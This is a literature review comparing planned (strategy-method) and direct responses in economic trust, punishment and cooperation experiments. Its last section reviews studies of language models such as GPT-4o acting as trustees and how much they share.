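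The two written formats produced nearly identical returns, as the table shows, although trustors sent about 9 percent less under direct response. Handling real cash had a much larger effect, with trustees who had dollar bills in front of them returning less than half the share that the others did. Most of the gap between Solnick's planners and her cash players therefore comes from the cash, and comparing only those two groups would wrongly suggest that planning more than doubles repayment. The cash result fits the idea that money in hand tempts people.

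Solnick's experiment can't show whether planning changes how strongly returns depend on the transfer. Solnick mentions some differences between planners and other trustees for transfers of $4 and $9, but as Brandts and Charness point out, trustees in the written direct-response group received one of these amounts only once and the other never. Because trustors rarely choose some amounts, comparing the two methods at each amount would require many more direct responders than planners.

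### Why the Purdue and Solnick results might differ

Casari and Cason suggested several reasons why they found a difference and Solnick did not. One is that people may understand a game better when they respond to a real move. Brandts and Charness note that this should matter more in complicated games. The explanation therefore fits these results poorly, because a Purdue trustee had to choose one number while Solnick's planners had to choose 11, so misunderstandings should have been more common in Solnick's experiment.

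This explanation could still hold if higher stakes made up for the harder task, since people may read the instructions more carefully when more money is involved. A Purdue trustor risked the equivalent of one dollar, while Solnick's trustors could send up to $10. But a trustee who plays for more money also gives up more when she repays, so stakes could affect her generosity as well as her attention.

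The number of choices may also matter. In their wider survey, Brandts and Charness found that the two methods disagreed more often when planners made fewer contingent choices. The Purdue and Solnick results fit this pattern, but the reason for it is unclear. One situation should be easier to imagine vividly than 11, so a planner with one entry should behave more like a direct responder than a planner with 11 entries. Perhaps people filling in a long table change their answers to look consistent, while a trustee with a single entry has no other answers to match. This is a guess that neither experiment tests.

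Casari and Cason also suggested that the emotional "temperature" of the decision matters. Brandts and Charness thought this reasonable but found no general support for it when they sorted experiments by whether emotions were involved. An experiment that varied the number of rows and the stakes separately would help more than further argument about them. Chance is also a serious explanation, because so few people responded directly at Purdue.

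### Letting trustees change their minds

Fong and co-authors (2007) let trustees revise their plans for a small fee, so they could check whether the same people stuck to what they had planned. The trustor held a coupon worth either 0 or 4 to him, with equal probability, but 6 to the trustee. If he passed it on, she could send back up to four units, and the experimenters doubled each one. Passing the coupon is a sacrifice for the trustor only if it is worth 4 to him, so a trustee who cares about her partner's kindness should plan different returns for the two cases. She also planned a response in case he kept the coupon.

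Only 12 of the 80 trustees revised their plans after learning what had happened; six raised their returns and six lowered them. Fong and co-authors concluded that the strategy method had not systematically biased people's choices. They noted that the 15 percent revision rate was no higher than people's usual error rate in experiments, which earlier work had put at 15 to 25 percent.

This is decent evidence that plans are not just careless guesses, but weaker evidence that planners and direct responders behave alike. Trustees had to pay to change their answers, and people often dislike contradicting what they have just written. Brandts and Charness also caution that the option to revise may change the plan itself, because people may take a first answer less seriously if it isn't final. The even split could also arise if seeing the partner's move made trustees more reciprocal, with those who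 received a coupon becoming more generous and those who didn't becoming less so.

### Comparing treatments and pooling trust games

Cox and Hall (2010) asked whether the choice of method affects what researchers conclude about property rights. In their private-property game, the trustor sent money from his own funds, as in the usual trust game, but the trustee could also give away part of her original endowment. In their common-property game, the money began in a joint fund, and every unit the first mover took out reduced the fund by three. The second mover then divided what was left. Each unit the first mover did not take therefore kept three in the fund, much as each unit sent in the private-property game created three.

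Planned and direct responses led to the same conclusion about property in some statistical tests but not in others. Cox and Hall attributed the mixed results to missing observations in the direct-response data. Such gaps can make the two methods appear to disagree.

Pooling many trust games could in principle overcome the small samples. In *Cultures of Kindness*, Johnson and Mislin combined 84 replications of Berg and colleagues' trust game, with 11,913 participants from 29 countries, and recorded whether each used the strategy method. They expected the method to lower repayment, since a trustee who responds to hypothetical moves may feel less responsible for her partner. In their regression, the strategy method had no systematic effect on how much trustors sent.

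We can learn little from that about how much trustees returned. The Purdue trustors trusted about as often under both methods even though planners returned much less, so average transfers can stay the same while repayment changes. Johnson and Mislin also left out all-or-nothing games like the one at Purdue.

Johnson and Mislin (2011), in *Trust games*, expanded the collection to 162 replications with more than 23,000 participants. They found that trustors' transfers depended on whether payment was random and whether the partner was simulated, and that repayment depended on how much the experimenter multiplied the transfer. When one laboratory uses the strategy method and another uses direct response, such differences can easily be mistaken for an effect of planning. Even small experiments avoid this problem if they compare the two methods directly.

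### Dilemmas about when to stop

Trust can also build up over a series of moves. Murphy, Rapoport and Parco (2006, 2007) studied a game in which three people watch a payoff grow for up to 45 seconds. Any of them can end the game at any moment, and each does best by being the one who ends it. All three gain if everyone waits, but anyone who waits risks another player ending it first. Under direct response, players can see that nobody has stopped yet, while under the strategy method they choose their stopping times in advance.

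Late in the session, direct responders cooperated more. Over the last 30 rounds, their average payoff was higher (*p* < 0.001) and their games ended at more varied times. However, the two methods were tested in separate studies, one with 90 rounds and the other with 60, so the comparison is between rounds 61 to 90 of one and rounds 31 to 60 of the other.

It matters which study was longer because, if cooperation declines with practice, the group that played 30 extra rounds should cooperate less for that reason alone. Brandts and Charness say the strategy-method study was the one with 90 rounds, in which case extra practice could explain why planners cooperated less. But they also quote the researchers as having no reason to think that 30 more rounds would have changed the strategy-method results, which makes sense only if that study was the shorter one. In that case, direct responders cooperated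 more despite playing longer, and the result would be stronger than it first appears.

### How a shorter list of options could change behaviour

Hu and colleagues studied the centipede game, in which players take turns choosing to stop or pass, and whoever stops gets the larger of two payoffs. Their version had six stages, three for each player. They used two forms of the strategy method. In the full form, a player chose whether to stop or pass at each of her three turns, including turns she could never reach because she had already chosen to stop. In the reduced form, she chose to stop at her first, second or third turn, or never to stop.

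They wanted to test the dynamic cognitive hierarchy model, which Lin and Palfrey published in 2024. The model assumes that players differ in how many steps ahead they reason, and that everyone thinks the others reason less deeply than they do. It works as follows:

1. Each player has a level, 0, 1, 2 and so on. The proportion of players at level *k* is *f*(*k*) = e^(−τ) τ^*k* / *k*!, where τ is the average level. With τ at 1.25, about 29 percent of players are at level 0, 36 percent at level 1 and 22 percent at level 2.
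2. Level-0 players choose at random, giving every available option the same probability.
3. A player at a higher level believes that everyone else is at a lower level than she is, but she knows the relative proportions of those lower levels. A level-2 player therefore thinks that 44 percent of the others are at level 0 and 56 percent at level 1.
4. She updates these beliefs by Bayes' rule as she sees what her partner does.
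5. At each turn, she makes the choice with the highest expected payoff given those beliefs.

The reduced form changes behaviour through its effect on level-0 players, who choose at random. A level-0 player stops at her first turn half the time when she decides turn by turn, but only a quarter of the time when she picks from the four options in the reduced form. More sophisticated players expect this, so they have more reason to keep passing. The full form leaves level-0 behaviour unchanged, because choosing at random among all eight plans is the same as tossing a coin at each turn.

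One game in the experiment shows how this affects a player who is not choosing at random. In simplified units, stopping at stage 1 gives 1 to the player who stops and 0 to the other, and every pass adds 0.8 to both amounts. If nobody stops, the first mover gets 5.8 and the second mover gets 4.8.

A level-2 first mover at stage 5 can stop and take 4.2. If she passes, she gets 4.0 when her partner stops at stage 6 and 5.8 when he passes too. A level-1 partner always waits until stage 6 and then stops, because that gives him 5.0 instead of 4.8. She gets 5.8 only if her partner is at level 0 and happens to pass.

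Under direct response, she has already seen her partner pass twice. A level-0 player does that only a quarter of the time, so she now puts the chance that he is at level 0 at 17 percent. The chance that he passes again is half of that, about 8 percent. Passing would earn her 4.15 on average and stopping earns 4.2, so she stops.

Under the reduced form, half of all level-0 players choose an option that involves passing at least twice. She therefore estimates that, if play reaches stage 5, there is a 29 percent chance that he is at level 0 and a 14 percent chance that he will pass again. Passing is now worth 4.26, so she plans never to stop. Her payoffs and reasoning ability are the same in both cases, so she cooperates for longer only because she thinks a level-0 partner is more likely to have reached stage 5.

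### Six games chosen to show the effect

The size of this effect depends on the payoffs, so Hu and colleagues used the model to choose their games. They first ran a pilot with 16 people at National Taiwan University and estimated τ at 1.25. They then considered three families of centipede games. In linear games, each pass adds a fixed amount to both payoffs. In exponential games, each pass doubles both payoffs. In constant games, the total stays the same while the smaller share shrinks.

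For every game, they calculated the gap between the model's predictions for the reduced form and direct response, measured as the largest difference at any stage in the proportion of games that had already ended. From each family they picked one game with a large predicted gap and one with a small gap. The predicted gaps ranged from 7 percentage points in one constant game to 46 in the other.

They then recruited 192 people at Caltech and the University of California, Irvine, and had each play all six games under all three methods, without feedback between games. Direct response always came last, because players learn something about their partners' choices from it. Half the sessions began with the full form and half with the reduced form.

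Games lasted about a seventh of a stage longer under the reduced form than under direct response or the full form, a small difference in the direction the model predicts. If we count a game in which nobody stopped as ending at stage 7, the average end point was 4.002 under the reduced form, 3.859 under direct response and 3.861 under the full form. The reduced form differed significantly from both direct response (*p* = 0.044) and the full form (*p* = 0.025).

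Direct response always came last, so practice or fatigue could have contributed to the difference between it and the reduced form. Practice and fatigue are less likely to explain the difference between the two kinds of plan, because Hu and colleagues alternated the order of the plans. That comparison suggests that how a plan is laid out can matter even when everyone plans in advance.

The model predicted the results of individual games less well. Direct response and the reduced form differed significantly only in the two constant games, and the model had predicted almost no effect in one of them. The reduced form delayed stopping by an average of 0.118 stages in the three games with large predicted effects, compared with 0.167 in the three with small predicted effects. When Hu and colleagues added random errors to the model and estimated it again from the pilot data, it predicted large effects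 in a different pair of games, and those games did show larger effects. They made this revision after seeing the main results, so confirming it requires a new experiment.

The constant games are also the least relevant to trust because their total never grows, so passing creates no gain for the players to share. In the four games where passing creates a joint gain, the reduced form and direct response did not differ significantly.

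Other centipede experiments summarised by Hu and colleagues had mixed results. García-Pola and co-authors (2020) used the two methods with separate groups and found that direct responders stopped earlier in three of four games. They found no difference in the fourth, as the model predicts. Kawagoe and Takizawa (2012) found no difference when the same people played the same game under one method and then immediately under the other, but Hu and colleagues think those players may simply have repeated their earlier choices.

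When the two methods give different results in these centipede games, planners usually cooperate for longer, but Murphy, Rapoport and Parco found that direct responders cooperated for longer. Choosing a stopping time in advance resembles the reduced form, so the cognitive hierarchy model seems to predict the wrong direction for their game. Experience could be part of the reason, since their players had dozens of rounds to learn how others behaved and would have less need to guess what a random partner would do.

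## When the difference disappears across games

Most of the evidence on planning comes from outside trust games, including ultimatum games, prisoner's dilemmas, markets and auctions. People usually made much the same choices whether they planned them in advance or responded directly. In a 2011 survey of 29 comparisons, Brandts and Charness found no difference in 16, mixed results in nine and a clear difference in four. Those four were the Purdue trust game, the stopping game of Murphy and co-authors, and two experiments on punishment. In each, direct responders either cooperated more or punished more than planners.

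### Why the count is weak evidence

Brandts and Charness admit that their sorting may look crude. Their "mixed" group includes one experiment in which different statistical tests disagreed and another in which the averages matched but the responses to low offers did not. They set aside the nine mixed results and found that the 16 to 4 split among the other 20 would rarely arise if "difference" and "no difference" were equally likely (*p* = 0.007). The conclusion holds if half of the mixed results are assigned to each category (*p* = 0.026).

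An even split is an odd benchmark, though. If planning never changed behaviour, one or two of the 29 experiments would find a difference by chance, and the rest would find none. If planning changed behaviour in every game, but each experiment had only a one-in-five chance of detecting the change, about four of 20 experiments would find a difference and 16 would not. So the count is about as consistent with a widespread effect that small experiments usually miss as it is with a rare effect.

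The 16 null results also come from very different designs. In at least five, people made a plan and could then change it or act differently. Bosch-Domènech and Silvestre, for example, asked 63 people whether they would insure their experimental earnings at each of seven levels of wealth, and only two changed their answer once they knew the actual level. Brandts and Charness point out that such consistency may only show that people dislike changing their minds. Some of the other null results come from auctions and forecasting tasks, where people have no kindness to repay.

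A later challenge came from Chen and Schonger's *Invariance of Equilibrium to the Strategy Method*, which collected 31 papers with 63 ultimatum experiments. They argue that the bias depends on the type of decision and on how much people care about moves that never happen, so counting results across unlike games can easily miss it. When they randomly assigned online participants to one method or the other in an ultimatum game, the methods gave different results. They also found a difference in a trust game.

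### Short plans, single rounds and emotion

Brandts and Charness also looked for features that set the four clear differences apart. They divided the 29 comparisons in three ways:

| Kind of comparison | Difference | Mixed | No difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two contingent choices or fewer | 4 | 3 | 6 |
| Three or more contingent choices | 0 | 6 | 10 |
| One-shot game | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Repeated game | 1 | 4 | 9 |
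| Emotions involved | 4 | 6 | 12 |
| Emotions not involved | 0 | 3 | 4 |

(The rows for one-shot games and for emotions follow the survey's lists of studies. Its running text leaves one comparison out of each.)

The contrast is sharpest when the comparisons are divided by length of plan, with all four differences in the group with short plans. If the four differences had fallen at random among the 29 comparisons, this would have happened about 3 percent of the time. The result is weaker evidence than it would be if no other divisions had been tried. One of the survey's reviewers warned that studies differing in so many respects will sometimes show a pattern by coincidence.

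A short plan is not enough to produce a difference, since six of the 13 comparisons with short plans found none. The apparent effect of a short plan may also reflect the use of punishment. Two of the four experiments that found a difference measured punishment, and the punisher often has only one or two cases to plan for.

Repetition matters less in these data. One-shot games produced three clear differences and repeated games produced one, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Brandts and Charness still see a hint that differences fade as people get used to a game. If they do, that would support Selten's approach of having people play first and plan afterwards.

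The result for emotion surprised the researchers, because many economists had assumed that people would respond differently to a real move ("hot") than in a plan made beforehand ("cold"). All four differences came from games the researchers classed as emotional, but so did 22 of the 29 comparisons. If the four differences were distributed at random, all of them would come from emotional games about 31 percent of the time. The category is probably too broad to be useful, because it groups a gift to an unlucky stranger with revenge on someone who has just lied.

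### Punishment rises when the slight is real

Five of the studies measured how often or how heavily people punish, and punishment was higher under direct response in all five. If each result were equally likely to go either way, this would happen one time in 32.

Brosig and co-authors (2003) found the most striking gap. As Brandts and Charness describe it, the first mover in their game chose between a generous and a selfish move. After a generous move, the responder could split the money at 12 German marks each or take 20 and leave her partner 4. After a selfish move, she could accept 7 marks while her partner got 10, or give up 2 marks to leave him with a loss of 4. Of the direct responders who faced a selfish move, 42 percent punished it, while none of the planners did.

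This game is also a trust dilemma. Both players earn more when the responder repays a generous move than when she accepts a selfish one, but she earns 8 marks more by not repaying the generous move. Brosig and co-authors found no significant difference between the methods in how often responders repaid. Planning therefore removed punishment in this game without measurably changing repayment. In a second version, punishing cost 7 marks instead of 2, and hardly anyone punished under either method.

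A 2003 experiment by Brandts and Charness shows a similar pattern. One player sent a message about her intended action, both players then chose simultaneously, and the second player could pay to punish or reward the first. When the first player had lied and chosen the unfavourable action, 56 percent of direct responders punished her, compared with 28 percent of planners. When she had announced the unfavourable action honestly, the rates were 27 and 12 percent. Reward rates for a favourable action differed much less (23.1 against 17.1 percent), and that gap was not significant.

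The other three studies are less clear. Falk and co-authors (2005) let players in a prisoner's dilemma pay to reduce one another's earnings. About the same share of cooperators chose to punish under both methods, but direct responders imposed nearly twice as much punishment on defectors. Güth and co-authors (2001) found that responders refused 44 percent of unequal offers under direct response and 30 percent when they planned their responses in advance. However, none of the 24 comparisons that Brandts and Charness tested was significant.

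In an ultimatum game over 10 units run by Oxoby and McLeish (2004), responders accepted 81.5 percent of offers when they planned and 76.7 percent when they responded directly. These averages are close, but most of the offers were reasonable ones that nearly everyone accepts. About half of planners accepted an offer of three, compared with just over a tenth of direct responders. For an offer of two, the figures were 39 percent and zero. These gaps look large, but Brandts and Charness did not have the data to test them. Proposers also rarely offer so little when they know that their offer will reach a real person.

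Two other experiments suggest the opposite. Armantier (2004) had responders in an ultimatum game name the lowest offer they would take, then showed them the actual offer and let them revise their answer. The computer accepted a revision only half the time, so the first answer still mattered. Over 60 rounds, responders revised 5.9 percent of their decisions, most often when the offer was just below their minimum. In those cases, the only revision that could change the outcome was to accept an offer they had planned to refuse, so seeing the actual offer made these responders more lenient.

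Offerman and co-authors (2001) found a similar softening in a game where each player's earnings depended on her own choice and her successor's. They recommended a harsh strategy to some players, which was to cooperate until someone defected and to defect from then on. With this advice, eight of 30 choices contradicted the player's own plan, compared with three of 31 without it. Typically, the player had adopted the harsh strategy but cooperated when it required her to defect. Players may therefore punish more out of anger at a fresh slight, but less out of reluctance to carry out a threat.

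How the experimenter asks for a plan also affects how tough the plan is. Blount and Bazerman (1996) asked some responders for the smallest share of $10 they would accept, and gave others a series of choices about specific offers. The median minimum was $5.00 in the first group and $2.50 in the second. Neither group saw a real offer, so comparing a stated minimum with a response to a live offer mixes the effect of planning with the effect of how the question is asked.

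The pattern for rewards is much weaker. Brandts and Charness found six studies that measured reward or cooperation. There was a significant difference in the Purdue trust game, a slight one in their own 2003 experiment, and none in the other four.

### Prisoner's dilemmas with no difference

Experiments have mostly found no difference in the sequential prisoner's dilemma, although the survey's pattern would make one most likely there because a plan has only two entries. In 2000, Brandts and Charness directly tested this game and Chicken, in which the worst outcome comes when neither player backs down. None of the three comparisons of second movers' responses came close to significance (*p* = 0.57, 0.26 and 0.77).

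Those participants each played twice, once in each role, and Brosig and co-authors suggested that this might explain the result. People who know they will also be on the other side may reflect more from the start, which could make a direct response less emotional and more like a plan. The explanation is plausible but hard to check, since different experiments on playing both roles have found more trust, less trust or no change.

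Reuben and Suetens (2008) used a repeated version that could end after any round. One group planned for four cases, depending on whether the round was the last and whether the partner cooperated. A second group knew whether the round was the last but planned for either move by the partner. A third group knew both facts before choosing. Cooperation was almost identical in the three groups (*p* = 0.992).

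Two related experiments test more directly whether being trusted changes people. In a 30-round social dilemma that Brandts and co-authors ran in 2009, the first mover picked one of two possible partners. Partners who knew they had been picked cooperated at an average level of 6.33 out of 10, and partners who chose before knowing cooperated at 6.71. In Falk and Kosfeld's (2006) experiment, an employer could impose a minimum on a worker or leave the worker free. Workers who were left free gave 23.6 on average when they responded directly and 23.0 when they planned in advance. Neither game showed the effect that should appear if trust provokes gratitude that planners fail to foresee.

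*Position Uncertainty in a Prisoner's Dilemma Game* (Anwar, Georgalos and SenGupta, 2025) extended the comparison to groups of five who moved one after another. Players in the last three positions did not know their place in the sequence and saw only how many of the two players before them had cooperated. The 85 participants, at Lancaster University, planned a choice for every such case over ten rounds, counted zeros in tables of numbers to clear their heads, and then played ten rounds by direct response. The researchers compared the direct responses only with planned choices for situations that players actually saw in the second part. Planners cooperated in 43.2 percent of decisions and direct responders in 45.9 percent (*p* = 0.236).

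The gap is small, and if the 850 decisions were independent, the data would rule out a difference much larger than 7 percentage points. But each person made ten decisions, so the real uncertainty is larger. Everyone also planned first, so practice could have hidden or created a difference. These players also responded little to one another's moves. Anwar and colleagues found no significant difference in planned cooperation between people responding to two cooperators and people responding to two defectors, and they classed 48 percent of participants as free-riders. If people barely react to a partner's move when they plan, there is little reciprocity for a real move to strengthen.

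### More than 8,000 people online

Small samples are the recurring weakness of this literature. Roel and Chen (2026), in *Strategy vs. direct-response method*, largely avoided it by recruiting over 8,000 people through Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks. (This is Zhuoqiong Chen, not the Daniel Chen who wrote with Schonger.) Participants played a sequential prisoner's dilemma and an ultimatum game in which the proposer chose between one fair and one unfair offer. The instructions used neutral language, without words such as "cooperate" or "fair".

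The experiment independently varied whether second movers planned or responded directly, and whether the earlier results shown to participants came from experiments with mostly selfish or mostly cooperative first movers. The second variation matters because a planner chooses her responses before her partner has moved, so her expectations about him might affect her plan.

Chen and Roel (2019), in *Strategy vs. Direct Response Method*, the plan they registered before collecting data, set out two ways this could happen, with opposite predictions:

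- Planners may not fully adjust their opinion of a partner to the move they are imagining. Those who expect defection then reward cooperation less often than those who expect cooperation.
- Planners may use unlikely entries as a cheap way to signal that they are good people. Those who expect defection then reward cooperation more often.

The researchers assigned each participant to one role for both games and to a new partner for the second. They planned three times as many participants for each direct-response group as for each planning group (1,500 against 500), because a direct responder answers only the move her partner made. With about 550 responses to each move, they expected an 80 percent chance of detecting a 10-point difference in how beliefs affected the two methods. They planned to recruit 4,000 people, and to double the number of observations if the order of the games mattered.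 The final sample was about twice the original target.

Roel and Chen found that planning did not appear to change how often second movers rewarded cooperation or refused unfair offers. But it made them less likely to cooperate with a partner who had defected, and less likely to refuse a fair offer. Roel and Chen interpret these two changes as fewer mistakes.

In trust-dilemma terms, planning did not change how much second movers repaid trust, but it made their cooperation more conditional because they rewarded defection less.

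The result is hard to reconcile with the logit model of errors, which predicts more mistakes in planning than in direct response. In that model, a second mover with a precision of 1 who loses 2 by cooperating after a defection still cooperates 12 percent of the time under direct response. For planning to halve that rate when the odds of a defection are even, her precision would have to rise to nearly 3, which means planners would have to think much more carefully than direct responders.

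That is possible, because a planner sees both of her partner's moves side by side, which makes it harder to mistake one for the other. A direct responder sees only one case and may click without taking in what it means. Fewer mistakes would also explain why only two of the four responses changed. Suppose half of second movers want to reward cooperation and none want to reward defection. If everyone picks the wrong option 10 percent of the time, 50 percent cooperate after cooperation, because the mistakes in each direction cancel out, and 10 percent cooperate after defection. If planning cuts the error rate to 5 percent, the cooperation rate after cooperation stays at 50 percent, while the rate after defection falls to 5 percent.

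Refusing a fair offer in the ultimatum game is easier to call a mistake than cooperating with a defector in the prisoner's dilemma. The refusal costs both players money and punishes someone who has done nothing wrong, whereas the cooperation can be deliberate. In the version of the dilemma with payoffs of 15, 30, 50 and 70, a second mover who cooperates with a defector gives up 15 to give her partner 40 more, which might appeal to someone who cares about the total. Planning may therefore have reduced some real generosity as well as careless errors.

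The finding on unfair offers also conflicts with the five earlier studies of punishment. Where rates are available, the gaps in those laboratory experiments ranged from 14 to 42 percentage points, and gaps that size should have been easy to see in a sample this large. Perhaps people get less angry at a stranger on a web page than at one in the same laboratory. Publication bias could also explain the conflict, since Brandts and Charness suspected that journals might favour studies that find a difference between the methods. On repaying trust, the large experiment agrees with most of the small ones.

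### Plans and the norm of matching

Planning could also change which rule people think they should follow. Columbus and Böhm (2021), in *Norm shifts under the strategy method*, studied a prisoner's dilemma in which each player could transfer 0 to 10 units. They asked people how much they would transfer in response to each possible transfer from their partner, and compared this with what the same people gave when both players moved at once and had to guess the other's transfer. In theory, someone who expects her partner to transfer 3 should give the same amount as she plans to give in response to a 3, but people gave less in the plan.

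The whole gap came from conditional cooperators (people who give more when others give more) who expected little of their partners. Columbus and Böhm's *Supplementary Materials for Norm Shifts Under the Strategy Method* reports significant differences at expected transfers of 0, 2, 3, 4 and 5.

In a second study, Columbus and Böhm offered an explanation by asking participants about norms under each method. The rule that stood out was to give half when people chose at the same time, and to match the other person's transfer when they filled in a table of responses. Someone who has 10 and expects a transfer of 2 would give 5 under the first rule and 2 under the second.

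This could explain some of what Roel and Chen called mistakes. If planners see a table with one row for cooperation and one for defection and conclude that they should match their partner's move, they will cooperate less with defectors even if they were not confused before. But the same rule should also make them reward cooperation more, which Roel and Chen did not find. The explanation is also harder to apply here because Columbus and Böhm compared planning with simultaneous play, where nobody sees the partner's move. A direct responder sees it and may think of matching just as readily as a planner.

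### Public goods and repeated partners

In a public goods game, each member decides how much to put into a common pot, which the experimenter increases and splits equally. The group does best if everyone contributes, but each member earns more by holding back. Fischbacher and Gächter (2006) had groups of four play ten periods under each method and varied which came first. Under the strategy method, participants filled in a table with 21 rows, one for each average contribution the others might make. Brandts and Charness report that average contributions were almost identical under the two methods. In at least seven of the ten periods, most people's actual contributions were within two tokens of what their table implied.

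That is stronger evidence than matching averages, because averages can agree while individuals change in opposite directions. Seale and Rapoport (2000) found something similar in a market entry game. The number of entrants was nearly the same under both methods, but individuals followed clear cut-off rules to different degrees.

Fischbacher, Gächter and Quercia (2012), in *The behavioral validity of the strategy method in public good experiments*, also found people's plans fairly consistent with their direct responses, especially in a one-shot game and in the later periods of a repeated one. The inconsistencies came mainly early in the experiment, and the researchers attributed them to strategic behaviour. Early in a repeated game, a selfish player may contribute to encourage others to do the same, even if she plans to contribute nothing in a single round. Her plan and her direct response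 then differ because she is solving a different problem in each.

A market experiment by Kübler and Müller (2002) helps show the role of repetition. Two firms set prices in turn for 15 rounds, and the second firm either chose a price in advance for each possible price of the first or waited to see the first firm's price. With a new rival each round, prices were nearly the same under both methods. With the same rival throughout, average prices were about 23 percent lower when the second firm waited. Firms in such a market cooperate by keeping prices high, at their customers' expense, so planning was associated with more cooperation here. When the rival stays the same, the plan is no longer fully hidden, because the rival can learn how the second firm responds and adjust to it.

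## Language models as trustees in one-shot trust games

No published study appears to have tested the same language model as trustee both by asking it for a complete plan and by telling it what the trustor sent. Separate studies have used each method, but with different models, games and prompts, so the evidence is indirect.

The missing experiment would be easier to run with models than with people. A researcher can start a fresh copy of the model for each question and tell it that it has received a transfer of whatever size the researcher chooses. This makes it possible to collect as many direct responses to a $4 transfer as to a $10 one.

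Many studies of trust in language models leave out the trustee's decision. In the trust-game prompt from *Can Large Language Model Agents Simulate Human Trust Behavior?* (2024), the model receives $10 and decides how much to give the other player. The model is also the sender in *Reasoning and the Trusting Behavior of DeepSeek and GPT* (2025). The single-turn tests in *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?* (2025) measure only what the model sends, and the multi-turn tests use scripted replies from the trustee. The Purdue experiment showed that sending is a poor guide to repaying.

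### What GPT-4o planned to return

Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, used a form of the strategy method. They described a game between players A and B to OpenAI's GPT-4o (August 2024 version), told it that it was equally likely to be either player, and asked what it would do in each role and what it predicted other participants would do. The model had to answer in a fixed format of at most 20 characters, which left no room for written reasoning. The researchers used three games with six sets of payoffs each, and asked each of the 18 questions 50 times, always in a new conversation.

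In the trust game, the trustor decides whether to invest, and the trustee decides whether to share the proceeds. In one version, each player gets 30 points if the trustor does not invest. If he invests, the trustee can give each of them 50, or take 80 and leave him with 20. Sharing therefore moves 30 points from her to him.

GPT-4o planned to share in 95 percent of trust games. In 2024, Van Leeuwen and Alger asked for the same kind of plan from 112 people, who planned to share in 33 percent. People's rate of sharing rose from about 23 percent when sharing gave each player 50 points to about 46 percent when it gave each player 70. GPT-4o's rate rose from 87 to 99 percent, although it had little room to increase.

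The prompt told GPT-4o to choose whatever it thought would maximise its points. Even when Lu and colleagues told it to act as a purely self-interested participant, it planned to share in 97 percent of trust games.

In the sequential prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4o's plans depended on the wording of the instructions, even though the model, the method and the payoffs stayed the same. With a prompt that the researchers had adapted for a machine, it planned to cooperate 98 percent of the time after cooperation and 2 percent after defection, which is nearly perfect reciprocity. With the original instructions for human participants, it cooperated almost unconditionally, planning to cooperate 95 percent of the time even after defection.

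Some of this cooperation may reflect confusion. Cooperating with a defector always lowers the second mover's own earnings, yet instructing GPT-4o to be self-interested raised its rate of doing so from 2 to 34 percent. Correctly applying the instruction to the payoffs would have lowered that rate.

The trust prompt printed in the paper's appendix gives player B a choice only if A goes right, but then lists the payoffs as if B had a choice only after A goes left. In both of its sample answers, player B also picks option 1, which seems to stand for sharing, so a model that imitates the samples will look trustworthy. Imitation can't be the whole explanation, because OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, two small models trained to reason before answering, almost never planned to share when Lu and colleagues gave them the same prompts.

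### What models did with a stated transfer

The evidence on direct responses is more limited. *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning* (2025) reports tests of the web versions of ChatGPT-4, Claude and Bard between November 2023 and January 2024. The chatbots returned 23 to 32 percent in the one-shot game, compared with 17 percent for people. But in each inquiry the chatbot played 30 games against itself, writing both the trustor's move and the trustee's response. This means that no other player had trusted it, and that earlier games could influence later ones.

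Yan, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games*, mostly measured how much models predicted trustees would return. They asked 20 models to imagine being a behavioural economist, showed them what five trustees had returned, and asked what fraction the next trustee would return. A computer used the answer to generate five new transactions for the next prompt, and the cycle ran 30 times. If a model combines the data with its prior expectations as Bayes' rule requires, its answers settle into a pattern that reflects those expectations, regardless of the starting numbers.

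GPT-4.1's predictions of how much people would return came closest to the 37 percent average in Johnson and Mislin's collection of human trust games. But a model's own returns may be quite different from those it predicts for people. In Lu and colleagues' trust game, GPT-4o predicted that 64 percent of other participants would share, while it shared 95 percent of the time itself.

In a side check, Yan and colleagues made GPT-4.1 the trustee. They showed it one earlier transaction, varied the investment from 0 to 8, and recorded how much it returned. This is the closest of these studies to the direct-response method, though the earlier transaction gave the model an example to copy. Predictions of these returns based on GPT-4.1's own expectations were off by about 12 percentage points, compared with 13 for predictions based on human data and 16 for predictions that started with no expectation.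 GPT-4.1's returns were therefore somewhat predictable, but Yan and colleagues don't report the average return, so these figures don't show whether the returns were generous.

| Study | Model | How the trustee answered | Trustee's result | Human figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | GPT-4o | Planned for both roles in one prompt | Shared in 95% of games | 33% |
| Lu and colleagues | o3-mini, o4-mini | Planned for both roles in one prompt | Shared in about 0% of games | 33% |
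| *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning* | ChatGPT-4, Claude, Bard | Wrote both players' moves in 30 games | Returned 23–32% | 17% |
| Yan and colleagues | GPT-4.1 | Answered a stated investment after one example | No average given | 37% |

### Why the gaps between studies say little about planning

The table does not show that planning triples a model's trustworthiness, because its figures measure different things. GPT-4o chose to share in 95 percent of its games, while the chatbots' figures of about 30 percent describe how much they sent back. The chatbots could return a modest amount, but GPT-4o had to share fully or keep everything.

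The human figures also vary between studies, from 17 to 37 percent, so a model that returned 25 percent of the money would look more trustworthy than people in one study and less trustworthy in another.

Differences between models can be larger than any effect of planning found in people. With the method and the prompt held fixed, the sharing rate in the trust game of Lu and colleagues fell from 95 percent to about zero when they replaced GPT-4o with o3-mini or o4-mini. A little extra training had almost as large an effect. They trained one copy of GPT-4o on 400 worked examples of selfish play in the prisoner's dilemma, and it then shared in only 9 percent of trust games. A copy trained on examples that mixed self-interest with a moral rule shared in 69 percent. (Both figures come from tests without cues about the model's identity.)

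*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models on 38 games. Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Rates also changed unpredictably between generations, falling from 50.3 to 1.5 percent among OpenAI's smallest models and rising from 8.3 to 56.8 percent in Google's Flash series. A planned response from a 2024 model could therefore differ greatly from a direct response from its successor, even if planning affected neither model.

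Extreme sharing rates also make it hard to detect a difference between planning and responding directly. If GPT-4o shares 95 percent of the time when it plans, responding directly can raise that rate by at most 5 points, and o3-mini already shares so rarely that its rate can hardly fall. A model that shares about half the time would be a much better subject.

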